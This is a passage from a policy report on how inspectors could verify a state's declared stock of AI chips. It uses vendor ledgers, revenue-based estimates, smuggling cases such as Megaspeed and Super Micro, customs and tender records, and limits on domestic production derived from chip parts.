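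*ohgood: a coordination body for compute governance*, which proposes a body to keep a register of chips, recommends that the register begin broad, because it is easy to drop chips later and much harder to trace and add them. A broad declaration is also easier to check for completeness, because sellers' records cover chips that went to sites of every size. If Country X had to report only its 40 large sites, it would declare 850,000 H100e, and inspectors with perfect sales records would find 150,000 missing although nobody had hidden anything. The inspectorate could require full details only for sites above, say, 1,000 H100e, but it needs at least a national total by chip model for everything below that. Consumer graphics cards, which are much harder to count, could be left out of the declaration.

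Declarations of small holdings also take the longest to collect. The draft's main text gives states 120 days to register every cluster, but the timetable in an appendix to the same paper schedules clusters above 10,000 H100e for day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest only by the second year. The appendix's timetable is more believable, although Scher and colleagues concede that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Inspectors who follow it should not judge whether the smallest holdings are fully declared during the first year.

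Scher and colleagues also outline a slower political route, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures each year, including the locations and capacities of data centers, before accepting any limits. Such exchanges are still some way off. In November 2026, a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

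### Military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will ask for an exemption, and some states may refuse to sign without one. But a state could use an exemption for military chips to explain away any discrepancy. Suppose a state leaves out 80,000 H100e at military sites, as the agreement allows, and hides another 50,000. Sales records would show 130,000 more than it declared, and the state could claim that all of them belong to the army.

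The draft allows no exemptions from the register, but it does allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some agencies may not want any monitoring and that other parties may find special treatment unfair.

Alternatively, the state could include military chips in its national total, by model, without giving their locations. This reveals less than it may seem to, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, even classified programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. But inspectors could not confirm that these chips were at military sites, or that they existed at all, so a state could list chips as military that were really at a hidden civilian site. The agreement would need to cap the share of chips declared without locations, or let inspectors see a sample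 of them at a neutral place.

### Rights to agree at the same time

The parties should agree on the inspectors' rights before the first declaration arrives, because a state has little reason to grant those rights once inspectors start finding gaps in its declaration.

The most urgent requirement is an order to preserve records. It should take effect at signature, since months can pass before an agreement enters into force and companies routinely delete old files. It should cover invoices, asset databases, shipping papers, electricity readings and the records of firms that close. Sometimes the records will not exist. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US agency's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only "Data Center Validated End Users", a class of buyers with special approval, must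 keep such logs and report twice a year. Other operators would have to start a log on the reference date.

Inspectors also need access to vendors and electricity companies. The declaring state can order its own utilities to cooperate, but many of its chip vendors will be foreign. The state should therefore waive any confidentiality it could claim over its purchases, and the vendors' home governments should require the vendors to answer inspectors' questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of sales data instead of complete records. This can work if the inspectors, not the vendor, choose the sample from a full list. Scher and colleagues also expect electricity data to be easier to share because it is less sensitive than other intelligence.

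The right to visit undeclared places is the hardest to obtain. Under the draft, a party that suspects a site can request a "challenge inspection", and officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before access. But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. An agreement meant mainly to reassure two rivals about each other would need a rule closer to the convention's.

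Finally, states need a way to correct honest mistakes without penalty. The first declaration will contain many, and an official who expects punishment for a wrong figure has a reason to defend it. The draft's 5-day clarification procedure and 90-day updates would reveal some errors, but the draft doesn't protect a state that reports its own. For example, a state could have until the first update to correct anything without penalty. A state could abuse this by hiding chips and "discovering" them when inspectors get close, so the protection should end for any site or purchase once inspectors have asked about it. The inspectorate should also keep every earlier version of the declaration to see how the figures change. Honest corrections will probably move the total both up and down, so a series of additions that each follow an inspector's question would deserve a closer look.

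### Country X's declaration

Country X agrees to these terms. Its declared total of 1,000,000 H100e covers the accelerators on its territory on 31 December, whoever owns them, including those in storage and at military sites. The 40 large sites hold an average of 21,250 H100e each, and inspectors could visit all of them within months. If the smaller sites averaged 500 H100e each, the other 150,000 would be spread over 300 addresses. To judge whether the total is right, the inspectorate needs an estimate of how many chips the country should have. The next sections build that estimate, beginning with the records of the companies that sold the chips.

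## Vendor sales and shipment records

Inspectors should start with the sellers' records, because few companies sell AI chips. Epoch AI's sales estimates cover flagship chips from six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, so its records and those of the companies that build servers around its chips would cover most of what a typical importing country has bought. The sellers wrote these records to collect payment and satisfy auditors, usually long before anyone asked for a declaration.

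### From chip designer to data center

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors and server makers, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Each company keeps records for its own reasons.

| Stage | Typical record | What inspectors can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Invoice to the server maker, serial numbers | Model, quantity, date |
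| Server maker | Build log matching chips to servers | Which chips are in which machine |
| Distributor | Invoice to the buyer, buyer's promise not to divert | The buyer's name |
| Border | Export filing, import declaration | Countries, declared value, recipient |
| Buyer | Warranty registration | Who claims to own the machine |
| Site | Support calls, orders for spare parts | Where the machine is running |

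In November 2026 journalists and a server maker used serial numbers to trace a rack of Nvidia chips back from a Shanghai company to a Malaysian customer. The company had pledged the rack, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 Blackwell-generation chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. US rules bar these chips from China without a license. Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents, and a public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte of Taiwan, according to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Three days after Bloomberg's story, Gigabyte announced that it had matched the numbers to shipments it made to the Malaysian customer in late 2025 but did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian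 customer* reports.

Gigabyte's ledger accurately recorded 72 chips going to Malaysia, but they ended up in China. An inspector relying on the ledger would therefore have counted 72 too many chips in Malaysia and 72 too few in China. Gigabyte says it requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, but this only works if customers keep the promise.

### Estimating units from published revenue

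Outsiders can't see these companies' ledgers, so they estimate chip sales from published revenue. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for "Compute", the part of its data-center business that sells chips and servers. It uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip generations, then divides each generation's share by an estimated price per chip.

In Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, for example, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About $2 billion of that came from software and cloud services, $13.3 billion (about 13%) from the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and $11 billion from the new Blackwell chips. That leaves about $76 billion for the H100 and H200, which make up most of the Hopper generation.

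| Chips | Revenue | Price per chip | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $76.0bn | $25,000–32,000 | 2.4–3.0m | 1 | 2.4–3.0m |
| Blackwell | $11.0bn | $33,000–42,000 | 0.26–0.33m | 2.5 | 0.65–0.83m |
| H20 | $13.3bn | $10,000–15,000 | 0.9–1.3m | 0.15 | 0.13–0.20m |
| All | $100.3bn | | 3.5–4.7m | | 3.2–4.1m |

This calculation uses Epoch's revenue figures and price ranges but is much simpler than Epoch's model, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input. For Hopper, the middle of the calculation's range is 2.7 million chips, about the same as Epoch's estimate for calendar 2024.

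Uncertain prices are the obvious weakness in estimating chip sales from revenue. Nvidia publishes no price list, and reports from the period put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources give the price of the chip alone and others give its share of the price of a complete server. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above that of the eight chips in it. Nvidia's revenue includes sales of some complete servers, so Epoch widened its price ranges to allow for them.

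The split of sales between chip generations can matter as much as price. At mid-range prices, $1 billion buys about 35,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 67,000 H100e of Blackwell. An analyst who assigns $10 billion of sales to the wrong generation would be off by more than 300,000 H100e, even if the prices were exactly right.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a test of the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, a gap of 460,000 chips or roughly 1.15 million H100e, and its Hopper overestimate offsets about a quarter of that H100e gap. Epoch suspects that errors in its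 prices or its revenue split caused the difference but has not fully resolved it, even though Nvidia discloses more than any other vendor.

Epoch's method for estimating the number of chips depends on the designer. Google doesn't buy its TPUs on the open market, so Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which manages their production, and divides that by a price per chip built up from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates of volume.

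### Who owns the chips

The next step is to divide the total among owners. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's share. Epoch AI puts Microsoft at 21% in 2024, Meta at 11%, and Amazon and Google at 8% each. It then raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%, because discounts give big customers more chips per dollar.

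These shares are rough. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, while the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. An 11% share of Epoch's 2.7 million would be about 300,000. Meta never confirmed that it carried out this plan, so public figures for one of the world's largest buyers differ by more than 100,000 chips in a single year. Estimates are much tighter when an owner publishes its own count. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and Epoch's 90% range for its fleet a year later is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e.

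The named owners add up to 15.7 million out of 20.2 million, or 78%, which is the figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite. These numbers are in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than chips, since China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of its share of computing power. The share of physical chips with a known owner could be lower than 78% if smaller owners tend to have older hardware.

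Koopmanschap and Barten also write that Epoch "traced" these units, but Epoch assigned most of them to buyers by estimated share of revenue. Epoch can say that Microsoft bought about a fifth of what Nvidia sold, but not which chips those were or what country they are in.

The unnamed remainder matters more to an inspectorate than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners it cannot fully break down, mostly neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI chips). Many of these are probably outside the United States. Nvidia says that 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue came from "sovereign AI", national projects mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. The 78% figure could therefore describe very little of the stock in a country like Country X.

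### What the ledgers would add

An inspectorate with access to the sellers' confidential ledgers would have the model, quantity, date and delivery address on each invoice, so it would not need to estimate prices or revenue splits. It could also check one company's ledger against another's. Suppose a designer has invoiced a server maker for 10,000 chips. According to its build logs, the server maker has shipped 9,300 of them in machines. It has another 450 in its warehouse and has returned 50 as faulty. It has no record of where the other 200 went, and a gap that small could not be found from public revenue figures.

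Ledgers would also establish when chips were delivered. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, which is often a server maker, and the finished server may reach its owner weeks or months later. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch leaves that inventory out of its ownership figures. Inspectors could use delivery records to work out which chips had arrived by the reference date and which were still on the way.

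Governments hold records of some of these transactions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices held by China's tax administration, which show a Chinese company, Sharetronic, selling 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary for $92 million. The invoices did not make clear which chips the servers contained. Customs data have similar gaps. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, and says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

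### Megaspeed's missing chips

The best public example of a sales-based check concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers to customers such as Alibaba. Megaspeed began in 2023 and within two years was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a Thai summary of Bloomberg's investigation, customs data from the two countries showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025.

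Bloomberg, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), reported that Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 GPUs, 37% of Megaspeed's imports, were unexplained. Epoch estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that four-fifths were Blackwells.

Nvidia said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it gave no number. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites later Bloomberg findings that weaken this account. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers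 and other partners that was 50,000 too low.

It isn't clear whether these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, Nvidia may have checked the warehouses against an incomplete list and found every chip on it while tens of thousands more were somewhere else. An inspectorate could miss chips in the same way if it relied on the chip designer's records and never asked the server makers for theirs.

Megaspeed's imports exposed a similar weakness in vendor records. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. The customs value looks realistic, since it comes to $44,900 per chip, within Epoch's estimate of $38,000 to $49,000. If the chips came through resellers, Nvidia's list of sales to Megaspeed would not include them, leaving out about 44,000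 H100e.

Much of the rest is allegation, and the authorities have confirmed only a few facts. The US Commerce and Justice Departments said on 16 November 2026 that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean police in June. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the departments disclosed no charges. A week later the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist because of the risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened.

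The Wall Street Journal has reported that some of Megaspeed's servers went to a Shanghai company in breach of US export controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The rack that Gigabyte traced was in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. But *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was its customer.

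CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country. His trade ministry had spent months investigating without establishing whether it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 and found "unused racks, no Nvidia GPUs", according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. A raid on one unit can't show where the company's other chips are, and nobody has publicly accounted for the 50,000.

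Reuters obtained 110 contracts, orders, deposits and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025 linked to Megaspeed and worth $13.3 billion. The Romanian report *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (Mediafax, 2026) says these documents do not prove that anyone shipped the equipment to China illegally. Their total value is also almost three times that of Megaspeed's known imports. Some orders may never have led to deliveries, and a deposit and an order can refer to the same machines. Inspectors should count deliveries, and use orders only to find deliveries they have missed.

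### Where sales records mislead

The billing address on an invoice may not be in the country where the chips are. In 2024 Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue by billing address. But Nvidia says that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices, and that shipments there were less than 2% of its revenue in that fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. An inspector who relied on billing addresses would have greatly overestimated Singapore's stock of chips.

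Delivery addresses are better, but they too may not show where the chips end up. Fortune (2025) reported that Dell and Super Micro sold servers to companies in Singapore that sent them on to Malaysia, and that Singapore's government said it did not know whether they stayed there. Prosecutors in Singapore have since charged a company director over 917 servers that two firms bought from a third in 41 transactions. Each resale adds another company whose records inspectors would need.

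A dishonest buyer can also make an export look like a domestic sale. Lenovo agreed to sell over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips, for about $160 million, to a customer it took to be an ordinary American buyer. Lenovo says the customer falsified its identity and paperwork, according to The Wire China, and court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. By Epoch AI's reading, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 chips reached China, though Lenovo's records would have placed them in the United States.

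Some AI chips are used by the company that designs them instead of being sold to a customer. For example, TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom's invoices could show how many TPUs Google received, but if Google put 20,000 of them in a data center in Country X, Country X would not appear in any vendor's records. Inspectors would need import declarations or Google's own records to find them.

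Vendors also have reasons not to investigate their customers closely. A company that reports missing chips may lose a large customer and invite an investigation of itself. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner in November 2026, seventeen months after the ban on sales. This doesn't establish that Nvidia ignored diversion, but vendors' incentives are a good reason to have someone else check their customers too.

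Vendor insiders can also be a problem. US prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, of using a sham buyer to get its servers into China, in a scheme they value at $2.5 billion. He has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant (Fortune, 2026).

Records from a chip designer's suppliers can partly check its sales records. Every accelerator uses wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates how much of each a given volume of sales should have required. If a designer bought enough memory and packaging for far more chips than it recorded selling, inspectors can ask where the rest went. The comparison has to allow for unsold chips and for the weeks or months between making the parts and selling the finished chip, so it would catch a large omission by the designer but not a few thousand diverted servers.

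### Country X's purchases

Country X's foreign vendors share their sales records and report selling 900,000 H100e to its buyers, including the local subsidiaries of foreign cloud companies. Delivery records show that the buyers installed 50,000 of these abroad, which leaves 850,000 on Country X's territory. Deliveries around the reference date could change this figure by about 30,000 either way, and doubtful delivery addresses could change it by another 20,000, so the inspectors use a range of 800,000 to 900,000.

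If they had only public revenue estimates, with an error of 15% like Epoch's for Blackwell, their range would be roughly 720,000 to 980,000. Country X's declared 1,000,000 would be just outside it, and the difference would hardly be worth a question. With the ledgers, the declaration is clearly 100,000 to 200,000 *higher* than the vendors' records can explain. (That the vendors' 850,000 equals the declared total for the 40 large sites is a coincidence, since the vendors' figure covers sites of every size.)

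A declaration can be incomplete even if it exceeds the sales records, although a state hiding chips would be expected to declare too few. Country X must have acquired the extra chips from someone other than these vendors, and the same source may have supplied others that it did not declare.

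## Chips that foreign vendors' records do not show

Country X declared 150,000 H100e more than its foreign vendors delivered. The extra chips could have come from its own factories or from smugglers, who buy chips openly in one country and secretly ship them to another. The foreign vendors' records omit the domestic chips and list the smuggled ones under other countries. Most methods for estimating either source come from studies of China, where both are large.

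### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch made two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China, one from chips diverted out of legal trade and one from chips resold inside China. The two should be about the same, because each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold.

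The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| A broker called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
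| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because Epoch rounded some of them.) Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. One of the smaller cases is a Florida prosecution. Fortune reports that the defendants allegedly used a fake real-estate company to ship 400 A100s, the H100's predecessor, to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

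Epoch then adjusts the total because some allegations may be wrong and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered, which it estimates at about 25%.

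A rough version of Epoch's estimate uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure is 106,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's is 56,000, and the other cases add about 30,000, which makes 192,000. At 80% accuracy, that leaves about 154,000. If those are a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

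Changing only the detection rate in the rough version nearly reproduces that range:

| Detection rate | Smuggled total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 260,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch based its 25% figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggled chips should be detected more often than other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, and the largest schemes are probably also the easiest to notice. If they are, the known cases could contain well over a quarter of the smuggled chips, and Epoch's estimate of the total would be too high.

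Inspectors with access to serial numbers could estimate the detection rate from chips, which would be better than borrowing a rate from other smuggled goods. Suppose they visit sites in a country and find 200 chips that no vendor sold there, and 50 of the serial numbers match known smuggling cases. That would suggest a detection rate of 25% for this country's chips. The estimate would be biased if the sites that let inspectors in bought from different smugglers than the hidden sites did.

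The resale estimate starts with dealers in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and openly advertised. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that claimed to sell them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that did. Epoch, largely following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that each generally sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

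For April to July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the weaker H20, Epoch allows for dealers selling chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it by one dealer. Epoch then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in through private arrangements that reporters are unlikely to see.

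Multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells gives a very wide range, because both numbers are uncertain. About 75 dealers selling about 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. The low ends of Epoch's 2024 ranges multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends to 1.8 million. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

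Epoch combines the estimates by averaging random draws from the two models, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both models have long upper tails. For example, if each model gave 300,000, 500,000 and 1,100,000 as equally likely answers, each would have a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each, with equal weights, would give nine equally likely results with a median of 700,000. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, because both draws have to be extreme at once.

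That narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated. But five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of resale evidence, and both estimates rely on a few newspaper investigations. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either model's, so inspectors who need a cautious minimum should use the diversion model's 180,000. Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which is more confident than its own range justifies.

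### What the Super Micro case has established

Half of the computing power in Epoch's list of cases comes from one US prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents its account only as allegations. Prosecutors say a sham company in the $2.5 billion scheme was based in Southeast Asia and bought the servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To hide the shipments, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a later US government inspection.

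The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, not of the servers known to have reached China. Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth about $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. In proportion to value, that is about 29,000 of the 141,000 H100e that Epoch lists. Prosecutors also allege that most of the company's servers went to China, which is why Epoch counts at least half.

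Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of three defendants, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. Epoch cites a plea agreement for only one of its chip counts, the 1,776 chips that Lenovo sold for a supposed American user, which make up 0.6% of Epoch's total.

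An investigation commissioned by Super Micro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company sold controlled products to banned buyers (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). But an earlier internal investigation, in 2024, had reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company knew of diverted products, even though the scheme was already running by the prosecutors' dates. This is another reason for inspectors, not vendors, to choose which transactions to examine.

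Other governments are still investigating. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

### Tenders and customs records

Inspectors can also look for individual purchases. Chinese universities, agencies and military units publish tenders, which often name the chip and the quantity, and contract awards, which name the supplier. The nonprofit C4ADS reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

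One contract in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) supplied a state research institute with four A100s for a communications platform. The United States had restricted exports of the A100 to China since October 2022, and the supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. A tender like this gives inspectors the buyer, the chip model, the quantity, the date and a company to question.

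Tenders can also reveal networks of suppliers. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Tom's Hardware reports that in about 500 instances, a military unit was trying to obtain Nvidia hardware.

A tender does not always lead to a purchase, however. One of the four examples C4ADS published was a tender that had not yet produced a contract. Tender records also miss purchases by private companies that don't publish tenders, and buyers can hide a few chips in a large mixed order. Some records don't name the product. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply institutions on a US trade blacklist, but the records did not confirm that every deal included Nvidia products.

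Customs records are better evidence that equipment moved. The open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found that a Vietnamese company had shipped 8 A100s to a Hong Kong company in July 2024 and 16 more in October. Press and company records linked the Hong Kong buyer to an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. The customs records trace the A100s only as far as Hong Kong, but the ownership link makes the manufacturer a possible next place to look.

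Inspectors would estimate a country's holdings by subtracting recorded exports from recorded imports. If 1,000 chips entered a country and 700 left, 300 should remain. But if the 700 left in boxes labeled as computer parts, the estimate would be 1,000, and the destination country's records might show none arriving. The same false label would cause both errors, and neither would stand out in that country's own records.

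Shipments can also take long routes. The Wire China describes chips from the Lenovo case traveling from a distribution center in North Carolina to New York, then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. Inspectors would need records from the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong to trace them.

The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 540 chips at $25,000 each. Adding the 56 chips from universities brings the total to about 600, or 0.1% of the 466,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Inspectors can't scale these records up to a national total without knowing what fraction of the chips they capture.

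Inspectors could use published contract awards to test a declaration. For example, they could check whether 200 chips listed in those contracts appear in the declaration. If only 180 do, 10% of the sample is missing, and the contracts name the buyer of each missing chip. Finding all 200 would be weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because a state has little reason to hide purchases it has already published.

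### Estimating domestic production from parts

Chips made and sold in the same country never pass through customs. With access to the factory, inspectors could read its production logs and delivery records. Without it, they have to estimate output from the parts. An accelerator needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), memory, and packaging that joins them. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

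*accelerators made ≤ the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (memory ÷ memory per accelerator) and packaging capacity*

The number of silicon wafers a country has used puts a loose limit on how many chips it could have made. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. If 40% of them work, 1,000 wafers produce 32,000 good dies, enough for 16,000 chips. If 20% work, the same wafers produce enough for 8,000. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of these dies, gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. Outsiders don't know the exact share of SMIC's dies that work.

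SMIC also makes other chips on the same production lines. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and expected Huawei's accelerators to need at most 20,000 of them. If that is right, wafer supply no longer limited Huawei's accelerator production.

Counting Chinese wafers would also miss dies made abroad. Huawei got around export controls to stockpile over 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. Huawei used them for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. An inspector who assumed that Chinese-brand chips contained only Chinese-made dies would have set the upper limit on Huawei's output far too low.

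High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the logic dies, gives a tighter limit. In a study of Huawei published after its estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI calculated the company's 2026 output by matching each model to its likely source of memory:

| Model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
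| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Epoch converts this to 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so output would nearly double in a year. The 2026 figure is a forecast based partly on company plans. The 750,000 chips in the top row come from a press report of what Huawei intended to ship. Epoch checked that number against memory supply and found that a Chinese supplier probably had enough for hundreds of thousands of chips. The Wall Street Journal also reports that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, but that report could reflect the same plans and so not be independent confirmation.

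An inspector can also check the chip count against revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. If it sells 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 per chip, much less than the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for a 950DT. Cheaper models, or chips that Huawei uses in its own data centers, may explain the difference. An inspector should ask about it, because Huawei may instead expect to sell fewer chips than Epoch thinks it will make.

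Estimates of domestic production and smuggling need a clear boundary so that no chip is counted twice. A chip built in China around smuggled Korean memory is domestic output, so also counting its memory as a smuggled accelerator would inflate the total. Foreign memory makers' sales records can help set an upper limit on estimates of domestic production, even when the finished chips never leave the country.

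A state could keep its declared total down by delaying the last production step until after the reference date. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged chip, Tom's Hardware reports, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. If the reference date is 31 December, most wafers started after April will still be unfinished. The declaration should therefore list loose dies, memory stacks and unfinished chips separately.

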